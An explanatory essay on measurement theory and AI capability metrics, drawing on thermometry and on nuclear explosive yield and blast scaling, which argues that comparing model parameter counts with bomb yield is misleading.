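# How to measure AI capability, and why comparing model size with explosive yield misleads

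## What a capability number can and cannot say

Measuring AI capability means assigning numbers to AI systems to express how well they can do things. Some common numbers describe what went into a system, such as its size or the amount of arithmetic used to build it. Others describe what the system can do, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly or the length of the jobs it can finish. People use these numbers to rank systems, to plot progress over time, and to say that one system is some number of times as powerful as another. Some people compare them with physical quantities such as a bomb's explosive yield, which is the energy it releases, stated as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. A number can be good for ranking systems but useless for stating multiples, because ranking requires the least of a number and stating a multiple requires the most.

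### Parameters, training compute and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that series, and the parameter count is how many there are. Training sets their values automatically, through trial and correction on examples. A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, one per connection. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions, as Perrier (2025) notes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

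Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Passing one input through the layer just described takes about two million operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training repeats this for a huge number of examples and uses further operations to calculate how each parameter should change. The total depends on both the amount of training data and the size of the network, so two models with the same parameter count can differ widely in compute.

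A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob calls the typical benchmark a grab-bag of tasks with a rule such as "fraction completed". The score depends on which tasks were chosen. If a new model gains 20 percentage points on a test of 300 hard mathematics problems, the score alone doesn't show whether the model improved at mathematics generally or learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

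Parameter numbers and benchmark scores are sound as counts. A model with 200 billion parameters has twice as many as one with 100 billion, and a model that scores 20% has solved twice as many problems as one that scores 10%. But it is misleading to read these numbers as amounts of capability.

### Which statements a scale supports

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. He wrote after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and had failed to agree. Apart from numbers used only as labels, like those on football shirts, his classification has three levels.

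An ordinal scale gives only order. The standard example is mineral hardness, ranked by which mineral scratches which. Any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary, so every value *x* can be replaced by *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only change allowed is multiplication by a positive constant, as when converting inches to centimetres.

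A statement about measured quantities is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every transformation the scale allows. Otherwise its truth depends on somebody's choice of numbering, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, science has little use for such statements.

If capability scores only rank models, they can't show how much better one model is than another or whether progress is accelerating. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 1, 2 and 4. The third model's score is twice the second's, and the gains grow from 1 to 2. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would record the same ranking, but the third score would be only one and a half times the second, and the two gains would be equal. Scores of 1, 3 and 4 would also keep the ranking but show progress slowing down. Even a common transformation can change the trend. Taking the base-2 logarithm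 of 1, 2 and 4 and adding one gives 1, 2 and 3, which turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

| Scale | Allowed change | What 1, 2, 4 may become | Strongest claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | 1, 2, 3 | The third model beats the second, which beats the first |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | 110, 120, 140 | The second gain was twice the first |
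| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | 10, 20, 40 | The third model has twice as much as the second |

Stevens offered a quick test that works well on AI claims. If a scale still serves its purpose after a constant is added to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still serves its purpose after every value is squared, it is not even an interval scale. A leaderboard used only to show who is ahead would still work after squaring, so Perrier classifies leaderboard ranks as ordinal. Perrier classifies parameter counts, training time and energy use as ratio measures. The only interval example Perrier gives is a "hypothetical" capability score derived from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability and task difficulty together from patterns of success and failure.

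The most influential account of what justifies using the stronger kinds of scale is the representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz and colleagues set out in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarises measurement under this theory as the construction of mappings from relations among things to relations among numbers. For example, we can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to form their sum, and these operations obey the same rules as "greater than" and "plus" do among numbers. "Twice as long" then has a physical meaning, which is that one rod matches two copies of the other laid end to end. But there is no agreed operation that joins two copies of a weak AI model into one model with double the capability.

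Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that one can also build interval scales without joining objects together. Their method scales two attributes at once by observing how they jointly produce a third, as temperature and pressure together determine the volume of a gas. Researchers have long disagreed about whether mental attributes pass tests of this kind. The psychologist Joel Michell complains that his colleagues assumed a quantitative structure and never seriously checked for one. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that item response models do test the assumption, because the data can fail to fit them.

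Even ranking systems by capability assumes that any two can be compared, and that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Perrier warns that these assumptions may not hold, since a system can excel at some tasks and lag at others. Vaintrob describes two such systems. One solves about 40% of a test's easier problems and 20% of its hardest, while the other solves 60% and 5%. To rank them, someone must first decide how much the hard problems count.

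The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of Stevens's scheme overlook the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself wrote that averaging ordinal scores is strictly improper but often leads to fruitful results, and that the error is only as large as the inequality of the steps between scores. That is a fair defence of averaging test scores to see which model tends to do better, but it doesn't support claims about the size of the steps.

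### How temperature acquired its scale

Ratios of temperatures are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts from absolute zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, with zeros set by convention, so their ratios don't show how many times hotter one object is than another. An object at 60 °C and one at 30 °C have a temperature ratio of 2 in Celsius, about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and 1.1 in kelvins (333 to 303). Ratios of temperature differences are the same on all three scales, so the step from 20 °C to 30 °C is half the step from 100 °C to 120 °C on each. A benchmark score of zero resembles the Celsius zero. It marks the point where the test begins to register, and a model below that point may still be capable of a good deal.

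Temperature measurement took a long time to get this far. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standards, according to NYU's course notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, partly solved this problem. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish thermometers, which register quantities, from thermoscopes, which register only hotter and colder.

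Agreement at the fixed points did not bring agreement between them. A table of Chang's that NYU's notes reproduce compares thermometers filled with different liquids, all set to read 0 and 100 at the same two points:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three liquids give the same order for these five temperatures, but the gaps between the temperatures differ from liquid to liquid. Suppose a room warms from 25 to 50 on the mercury thermometer in one hour and from 50 to 75 in the next. The warming is steady on the mercury scale, but it accelerates on the water scale, where the temperature rises 21 degrees in the first hour and 31 in the second.

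Nobody could settle the matter by checking which liquid expands evenly with temperature, because that check requires a thermometer already known to be right. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that the question had no correct answer until people chose a standard liquid by convention. Chang describes a gradual way out, in which scientists used instruments to support a rough theory, used the theory to correct the instruments, and then repeated the process. Thermodynamics eventually gave temperature a meaning independent of any particular liquid, but even that may not have been enough to justify calling one thing "twice as hot" as another. In *Does Temperature Have a Metric Structure?* (2011), the philosopher Bradford Skow argues that thermodynamics gave only weak reasons to believe in such multiples, and that the strong justification came with statistical mechanics, which explains heat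 by the motion of molecules. In a simple gas, doubling the temperature in kelvins doubles the average energy of that motion.

In *General capability* (Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August 2026), Gregory Lewis asks whether AI could follow the same path. He says it might, since researchers can reset, rerun and alter AI systems in ways they cannot with human subjects. But he thinks the starting position is worse. Thermometric liquids all expand roughly in line with one another, whereas one measure of AI rises linearly while another rises exponentially. AI also has few external references comparable to freezing and boiling points.

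### From the reading to what one cares about

Lewis also points out that using a test result involves two steps, either of which can go wrong. The first goes from the score to what the test measures, such as from 6 out of 10 on a maths paper to skill at answering such questions. The second goes from that skill to what one cares about, which may be mathematical ability in general or usefulness to an engineering firm. The first step depends on reliability, because a short or noisy test gives an imprecise estimate even of the narrow skill. The second depends on construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to capture. A construct is a property, such as mathematical ability, that nobody can observe directly and that people must infer from indicators.

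Test scores can rank people by ability even when the two are only loosely linked. If one student outscores another, the higher scorer is probably better at maths, and a looser link only makes this less certain. If score and true ability follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, a standard statistical result gives the probability that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is the better one as 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 67% for a correlation of 0.5.

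Lewis holds that the inference stands as long as the correlations are positive, but this is slightly too generous for a chain of two links. Two correlations of 0.6 normally combine to 0.36, but the overall correlation can be as low as −0.28. That could happen if developers' efforts to improve test performance came at the expense of everything else that makes a model useful. If both correlations are 0.8, the overall correlation must be positive.

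Magnitudes do not carry over in the same way, even when a score correlates highly with ability. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 correlate with their own squares at about 0.97. Someone who knew only that a score tracked ability that closely could not tell whether doubling the score meant doubling or quadrupling the ability. A multiple carries over only if both links are close to laws and what the test measures is nearly identical to what one cares about. This is why, in Lewis's example, it is absurd to call a student who scores 6 out of 10 "50% better at maths" than one who scores 4.

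Sometimes a measurement is closely tied to the ability we care about. We can reasonably say that a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time over a short distance is very nearly what people mean by speed. Lewis contrasts this with football. Running speed is still measured on an excellent ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody thinks that doubling a player's speed doubles their footballing ability.

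AI tasks differ in how their value depends on the score. An autopilot's value depends almost entirely on the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, so a system that is right 90% of the time is as useless as one that is right half the time. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and further gains would matter less. The same ten-point gain could therefore add almost all of the value on one task and none on another, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

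Some capability numbers can still support more than a ranking. Lewis grants that people can often order the gaps too. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though no one could say how many times larger. People can make similar judgements about AI models when the gaps differ greatly in size, but not when the gaps are close in size or the systems differ in kind, which are often the cases people argue about.

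## What explosive yield measures

Explosive yield is the energy a bomb releases. Unlike a test score, it is measured on a ratio scale, so a 20-kiloton explosion releases twice the energy of a 10-kiloton one. But it does not destroy twice as much. Anyone who compares an AI model's parameter count to a bomb's yield has to distinguish multiples of energy from multiples of destruction.

### An energy with a true zero

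One kiloton means 1,000 tons of TNT, but the unit no longer depends on the explosive. By convention, a kiloton equals 4.184 trillion joules; *TNT equivalent* lists 4.184 billion joules for a single ton. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, likewise defines the kiloton as a fixed number of calories. Anyone comparing two yields can therefore ignore differences between batches of TNT, whereas thermometer makers had to consider whether mercury or alcohol expanded more evenly.

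The yield scale starts at zero energy, and yields can be added. The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The device had a core of about 6 kg of plutonium inside a casing of about 120 kg of natural uranium, which slowed the core's disintegration. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, cite an earlier breakdown of the official 21 kilotons into 14.5 from plutonium and 6.5 from uranium. Adding these two amounts gives the total energy released, just as adding the lengths of rods laid end to end gives their total length.

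Scientists can estimate yield in several independent ways. They can film the fireball, because a more energetic blast wave spreads faster. After an underground test, they can estimate yield from the strength of the seismic waves. They can also analyse the debris, a method called radiochemistry. Because these methods rely on different physics, scientists can use each to check the others. According to *Weapons Radiochemistry* (Hanson and Oldham, 2021), the Trinity scientists put their greatest effort into radiochemistry, which they thought was the most promising way to measure the bomb's efficiency.

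Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, explain the calculation. Each plutonium atom in the core either splits or survives. Chemists therefore measure the fission products and the leftover plutonium in a sample, and the efficiency is the number of fissions divided by fissions plus survivors. Complete fission of one kilogram of plutonium releases 18.2 kilotons, so:

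yield from plutonium = mass in kg × efficiency × 18.2 kilotons

If a sample shows 2 fissions for every 13 surviving atoms, the efficiency is 2/15, or about 13%, and a 6 kg core has yielded about 14.6 kilotons.

It is hard to find a sample that holds fission products and plutonium in the proportions the explosion produced. Estimates of efficiency varied by about 20% among the 1945 samples, and the original yield estimate was about 18 kilotons. The official figure of 21 kilotons seems to come from a 1963 reassessment that also drew on the 1946 tests at Bikini. Later researchers worked with trinitite, the glass that formed when the fireball melted desert sand. Two teams in the 1990s measured its caesium-137, a fission product that is still radioactive, and estimated yields of 13 and 40 kilotons.

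Caesium is a poor measure of yield because little of it forms directly in fission. Most of it starts as iodine and xenon, which are too volatile to settle into the glass with the plutonium. Selby and colleagues instead measured the stable molybdenum left by the decay of radioactive zirconium, which condenses much as plutonium does, and got 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. Norman and colleagues used caesium but counted only the part that forms directly, and got 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. They take this as the yield of the plutonium core alone and acknowledge that it is too low, because they assumed that caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass in equal proportions.

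Estimates of the energy Trinity released range from 13 to 40 kilotons. The researchers agree on what they are estimating, though, and they can trace much of their disagreement to the chemistry of one element. Their uncertainty about the amount does not change what "twice the energy" means.

### From energy to damage

According to Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, about 85% of a nuclear weapon's energy goes into blast and heat. The other 15% comes out as radiation, most of it more than a minute after the explosion.

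Blast damage depends largely on overpressure, which is how far the air pressure rises above normal. The handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives a rule for the distance *d* at which a bomb produces any chosen overpressure:

*d* = *d*₁ × *W*^(1/3)

Here *W* is the yield in kilotons and *d*₁ is the distance for a one-kiloton bomb. The formula uses a cube root because blast energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of distance, so reaching twice as far takes eight times the energy. The area of ground inside that distance grows with the square of the distance, and therefore as the two-thirds power of yield.

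The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. A one-megaton bomb (1,000 kilotons) has about 67 times that yield. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so the larger bomb's damage radius is about 4 times as large and the damaged area about 16 times as large. The table also includes a 120-kiloton bomb and the largest bomb ever tested, the 50-megaton Soviet Tsar Bomba.

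| Yield | Energy, relative to 15 kt | Blast radius | Blast area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 kt | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 Mt | 67 | 4.1 | 16 |
| 50 Mt | 3,333 | 15 | 223 |

The one-megaton bomb releases 67 times as much energy, but calling it "67 times as powerful" overstates the area it would flatten by a factor of four. For the Tsar Bomba, using the energy ratio in this way overstates the area by a factor of 15.

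The cube-root rule is an approximation that assumes nearly ideal ground and assumes that the larger bomb explodes proportionally higher up. It also leaves out heat. Heat spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so in clear air the range of burns grows faster with yield than the range of blast. Neither rule accounts for what is on the ground. The 21-kiloton Nagasaki bomb had a higher yield than the Hiroshima bomb but killed fewer people, partly because hills sheltered much of the city.

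### Equivalent megatons and accuracy

Cold War analysts had to compare arsenals with very different mixes of warheads. Adding up the megatons gave too much weight to a few very large bombs, so they used equivalent megatonnage, which raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the two-thirds power before adding:

equivalent megatons = *Y*₁^(2/3) + *Y*₂^(2/3) + …

A one-megaton warhead counts as 1. A 100-kiloton warhead counts as 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215, so ten of them count as 2.15 although their total energy is also one megaton. According to Atomic Archive, a single one-megaton bomb would destroy 80 square miles, while eight 125-kiloton bombs with the same total yield would destroy 160. This was one reason for building missiles that carry several warheads.

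The sum is a fair guide to damage if the targets cover a wide area and the blast circles don't overlap. If a town is smaller than the blast circle, the area of the circle outside it adds nothing to the damage.

A missile silo is small and built to survive anything but a very close explosion, so accuracy matters as much as yield. A standard index for such targets divides the two-thirds power of yield by the square of the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance raises the index fourfold, as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Even this index doesn't fully measure a country's ability to destroy its opponent's silos, which also depends on how many silos there are, how strong they are, and whether the opponent launches its missiles before the warheads arrive.

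The choice of measure could change which country appeared to be ahead. After the Soviet build-up that began in the mid-1960s, American officials put the Soviet Union ahead in delivery vehicles, equivalent megatonnage and the weight its missiles could carry, but the United States ahead in the number of missile warheads. Researchers still track such measures separately. The dataset behind Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) has indicators for warhead count, equivalent megatonnage and "counter military potential".

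### The atomic bomb per kilogram and per dollar

The size of the leap from conventional explosives to the atomic bomb also depends on what people divide the yield by. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) compares explosives first by energy per kilogram and then by energy per dollar. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the comparison as part of a search for sudden jumps in the history of technology.

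*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) uses tree stumps to illustrate the 1940s jump in explosive energy per kilogram. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Energy per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. At the earlier pace of at least 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken about 6,000 years. The AI Impacts study, last updated in 2020, estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace.

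AI Impacts used simple data from an online timeline of explosives and a Wikipedia table, but the result is robust. It still gets more than 3,000 years of progress if it assumes a linear trend or leaves out early gunpowder. The comparison also slightly understates the nuclear advance, because it counts the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man, the weapon dropped on Nagasaki, but only the explosive for conventional weapons.

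The picture per dollar is quite different. These are AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 planned US nuclear weapons (2013 plan) | $400 |

On these numbers, the first atomic bombs were not cheap for their explosive yield. The average divides the roughly $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, across nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each. The estimate for one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost "about $25 million". Nuclear explosives became far cheaper than TNT only later, and AI Impacts calls its figure for the planned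 weapons very approximate.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence on cost is thin. It had no long series of prices from which to measure a break in the trend, so it found no visible jump but could not rule one out. The conventional prices also cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear prices cover much more, so conventional bombs may have cost considerably more than the table suggests.

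Cost per ton of yield also differs from cost per unit of damage. By the two-thirds rule, 2,000 bombs of ten tons each would damage nearly 13 times the area of one 20-kiloton bomb with the same total energy. But delivering them would have taken a huge air fleet, since according to *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, the largest conventional bomb dropped in the Second World War contained about ten tons of TNT. One aircraft carried the atomic bomb. The table doesn't account for this difference in delivery.

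A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, objected to the dollar measure. The post had argued that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, with the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. The commenter accused people at AI Impacts of deliberately picking yield per dollar, a metric on which early nuclear bombs looked ordinary, to fit a narrative. The commenter argued that the important fact was that physics allows an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as any chemical one, and that this determined the strategic situation after the war. The commenter added that some smooth metric can be found for any invention, so finding one proves nothing.

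That last point is strong, and AI Impacts grants part of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* concedes that people can define arbitrarily many similar trends, and for that reason it counts the events that caused jumps, not the jumps themselves. *Discontinuous progress investigation* says the group chose trends it thought likely to contain large jumps, which is a bias opposite to the one the commenter alleged.

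The charge of picking dollars to fit a narrative is harder to support. The study opens with the 7,000-year jump and calls its own evidence on cost weak. It also explains that it looks at cost because some theories of gradual progress predict smooth trends in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in energy density. Cost also shaped the bomb's history. A reply in the same thread points out that the first uranium bomb used roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to skip the usual crude prototypes.

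The commenter's preferred metric also depends on a choice of which weight to count. Complete fission of a kilogram of plutonium releases about 18 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, but Fat Man, including its casing, released only two or three thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosive. The weight of the whole bomb is the relevant one for judging whether one aircraft could destroy a city, because the aircraft had to lift all of it.

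## Testing the comparison of parameter counts with explosive yield

The argument for comparing AI models with bombs is roughly as follows. The energy released by a single bomb grew about a thousandfold with the atomic bomb and about a thousandfold again with the hydrogen bomb, and each step changed war. The parameter counts of language models have also grown more than a thousandfold, so the models' power must have grown about as much, and the world should expect a comparable upheaval.

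The premises are sound, but it is doubtful that the conclusion follows from them. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and two years later its GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many, according to figures in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). The larger model was plainly better at writing and answering questions.

### Relatives of the comparison

No well-known author seems to have published the whole argument, but parts of it are common. The infographics company Venngage came close on its blog shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. It said that "the power of AI has grown over a thousand fold" in two years and offered parameter count as one way to quantify that power. The page is marketing, so it is evidence only that people talk this way.

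A picture that went viral around January 2023 also used size to suggest capability. It compared GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with a rumoured 100 trillion for GPT-4, about 571 times as many. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview, Futurism reported. Posts of this kind described the coming model's performance by its parameter count alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Tech Monitor wrote that the rumoured scale would point towards GPT-4 being the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches the human intellect. The Hindu described the picture as a comparison of training data, a mistake that hardly affected the story because the gap between the numbers looks dramatic whatever they count.

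OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size. Unofficial figures range from 1 trillion parameters, in a Semafor report that The Decoder cites, to the 1.8 trillion that Erdil uses, so GPT-4 was probably six to ten times the size of GPT-3. The rumour overstated its size by a factor of 55 to 100, but GPT-4's abilities still surprised many people.

The figure of 100 trillion seems to have come from a comparison with the brain. A lecturer explaining GPT-3 had compared its parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and had loosely called a future model GPT-4. This comparison has a better basis than the one with bombs, because both numbers count connections. Liu (2023), in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, uses it to guess how large a human-level model would need to be. Liu takes the brain to have 10^15 synapses and cites an estimate that one type of synapse stores about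 5 bits, which a single 16-bit parameter can hold. A human-level model would then need 10^15 parameters. Liu explicitly assumes that a GPT-like design is good enough and that only the numbers have to match the brain's.

The blog post *Random Thoughts on LLM Scaling and the Future of AI* (2026) uses a figure of 100 trillion synapses for the brain, a tenth of Liu's, and a guess of 2 to 5 trillion parameters for GPT-5. On those numbers, the brain has 20 to 50 times as many synapses as GPT-5 has parameters. On Liu's synapse count, it has 200 to 500 times as many. The blogger takes the gap as a reason to doubt grand promises about AI, while Liu uses the same kind of comparison to set a target for AI developers. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would match the brain's ability.

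The best-known recent comparison of AI with nuclear weapons doesn't use parameter counts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes it in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that a single bomb did to Hiroshima what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and that seven years later the hydrogen bomb "multiplied yields a thousand-fold once again". He thinks the hydrogen bomb was arguably as important a step as the atomic bomb, and he expects the same of the step from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

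Aschenbrenner measures growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, but he describes the resulting capability in terms of schooling rather than as a multiple. In his account, a roughly 100,000-fold increase in effective compute took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student in 2023. That comparison does not imply that the models became 100,000 times as capable. He concedes that even the comparison with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed".

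Forum writers have drawn looser parallels. *The Dangers of AGI* compares today's language models to machine guns and AGI to the atom bomb, which differ in kind rather than size. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the circumstances of developing the bomb and developing AI, citing a rivalry with a communist power, leaking secrets and a shortage of computing.

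Altman preferred a comparison with computer chips. At an MIT event in April 2023, he said that the attention to parameter counts reminded him of "the gigahertz race in chips", as VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* reports. Chip makers once advertised clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's work, but the work done also depends on how much the chip completes per tick. A 2-gigahertz chip that completes two instructions per tick gets through 4 billion a second, more than the 3 billion of a 3-gigahertz chip that completes one per tick. Fortune (2023) reports that Altman wanted the focus to be on "rapidly increasing capability" instead.

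Altman had an interest in playing down parameter counts, since his company had just stopped disclosing them. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing company Cohere, made a similar point when he told VentureBeat that developers might have made models "larger than necessary". If anything, the chip comparison is too favorable to parameter counts. Within one chip design, doubling the clock speed roughly doubles the number of instructions per second, until something else, such as memory, becomes the limit. Doubling a model's parameters doesn't reliably bring a comparable gain.

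### A count of parts and an amount of energy

Explosive yield measures the energy an explosion releases, whereas a parameter count describes how a model is built. Most parameters are weights on the connections between artificial neurons (Our World in Data, *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems*, 2026), so counting them is rather like counting the wires in a machine.

The nearest physical equivalent of a parameter count is file size. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes and a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. Liu calculates that storing the larger model on solid-state drives for a year would cost about $300 at 2018 prices. A file of random numbers of the same size would cost the same to store.

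If parameter count has a counterpart in a bomb, it is the bomb's weight, which weapon designers distinguish from its yield. The historian Alex Wellerstein discusses the ratio of yield to weight in *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013). Higher yields generally require heavier weapons, but the ratio varies widely. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released the energy of about 3.4 tons of TNT per kilogram of its weight. Estimates put the practical maximum for hydrogen bombs at about 6,000 tons per kilogram, so two bombs of the same weight could differ in yield by a factor of more than 1,700.

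It is unclear which number should represent a model's size. *Scaling AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "large" can refer to a model's parameters, the memory it needs, the computation needed to train or run it, or the cost of that computation. A mixture-of-experts model also has two parameter counts, a total and a smaller active count, because it sends each piece of text through only some of its parameters. Whether one model is ten times as large as another can therefore depend on which of these quantities is compared.

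### Changing the size without changing the output

A network's parameter count can grow a thousandfold without making the network more capable. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, a middle layer of 1,000 neurons, and 1,000 outputs. Each middle neuron computes a signal from the sum of its weighted inputs and sends that signal to every output, multiplied by the weight of the connection. With one parameter per connection, the network has 2 million parameters.

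Now copy every middle neuron, including its incoming weights, and halve all the outgoing weights. Suppose a neuron used to send a signal of 6 through a weight of 0.5, which added 3 to an output. The neuron and its copy now each send 6 through a weight of 0.25. Each adds 1.5, so together they still add 3. More generally, if *s* is the signal, *w* the outgoing weight and *k* the number of identical neurons that replace the original:

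*k* × (*w*/*k*) × *s* = *w* × *s*

This holds for every neuron and every input, so the enlarged network always gives the same outputs as the original. After one round of copying, it has 4 million parameters. After ten rounds, it has about 2 billion, 1,024 times as many as it started with, and still gives the same outputs.

Nobody builds models this way. Developers add parameters because training can use the extra room to find a better network, and larger models are often better for that reason. But the copying trick shows that extra parameters help only if training puts something useful into them. Yield is different because a thousandfold increase in yield is already a thousandfold increase in energy released.

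Training a model also changes its capability without changing its parameter count. Developers start with random parameters and adjust them billions of times, as teaching material from the University of New Mexico explains. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters both at the start of its training, when it could produce only gibberish, and at the end. A bomb that fizzles in a nuclear test may weigh as much as one that works, but its low yield reveals the failure, while a model's parameter count doesn't reveal whether its training failed.

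Among finished models, too, a smaller one can be more capable than a larger one. In December 2024 Erdil reported that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, outperformed the original GPT-4 overall on a wide range of benchmarks. It was therefore well ahead of the older GPT-3, though it had only 40% as many parameters. Erdil also estimated from the speed and price of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, that it had about 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The comparison between Llama 3.3 and GPT-3 is more certain because the developers published both sizes.

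### Whether a law connects size to effect

Comparing two quantities of different kinds can still be useful if a known law connects each to its effects. For explosive yield, that law is the cube-root rule, under which a thousandfold increase in yield damages about 100 times the area.

Parameter counts have nothing equivalent. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but these require the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. No general formula converts skill at guessing text into the ability to repair software or plan a cyberattack. Someone who knows only that one model has 1,000 times as many parameters as another can't work out how much more useful or dangerous it will be, if at all.

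A bomb's yield doesn't fully determine the number of deaths either, since that also depends on things like terrain, as at Nagasaki. But these factors affect only the last step, from blast to casualties, and the steps before it rest on well-tested physics. For parameter counts, even the first step depends on the data, the training method and the design of the network.

### A training run measured in kilotons

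If the trouble were only that parameters and kilotons are different units, converting an AI quantity into energy would solve it. The conversion is easy to do. Imagine a training run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

energy = 100,000,000 watts × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^14 joules

At 4.184 × 10^12 joules per kiloton, the run uses the energy of about 186 kilotons of TNT, more than twelve times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The units now match and the arithmetic is correct, but the result gives no information about what the model can do.

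A bomb's energy does the damage itself, because it comes out almost at once. In a data centre, chips turn electricity into heat over three months and the cooling system carries it away, so none of the energy ends up in the model. With chips that needed half as much energy for each operation, the developers could have trained the same model with 93 kilotons. If the run had failed on its last day and they had lost their saved work, they would have used nearly 186 kilotons without producing a model.

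Failures on a smaller scale are common. Liu writes that five engineers at Meta took three months in 2021 to train a model with 175 billion parameters. Without hardware faults, restarts and other lost progress, the training would have taken about 33 days. The energy used for this lost work adds to the total in kilotons but not to the capability of the final model.

GPT-3 is a smaller example of the same point. Harvard Medical School's *The case for maximizing AI models' efficiency—not size* cites an estimate that training it took about as much energy as 120 American households use in a year. If each household uses about 10,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity, the total equals the energy of about 1.1 kilotons of TNT. The households used that energy on things like refrigerators and air conditioning, so using as much energy as a small nuclear weapon releases does not make something comparable to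 one.

Energy figures are useful for planning power stations and estimating running costs, and for those purposes 100 megawatts counts as twice as much as 50.

### Thresholds and critical mass

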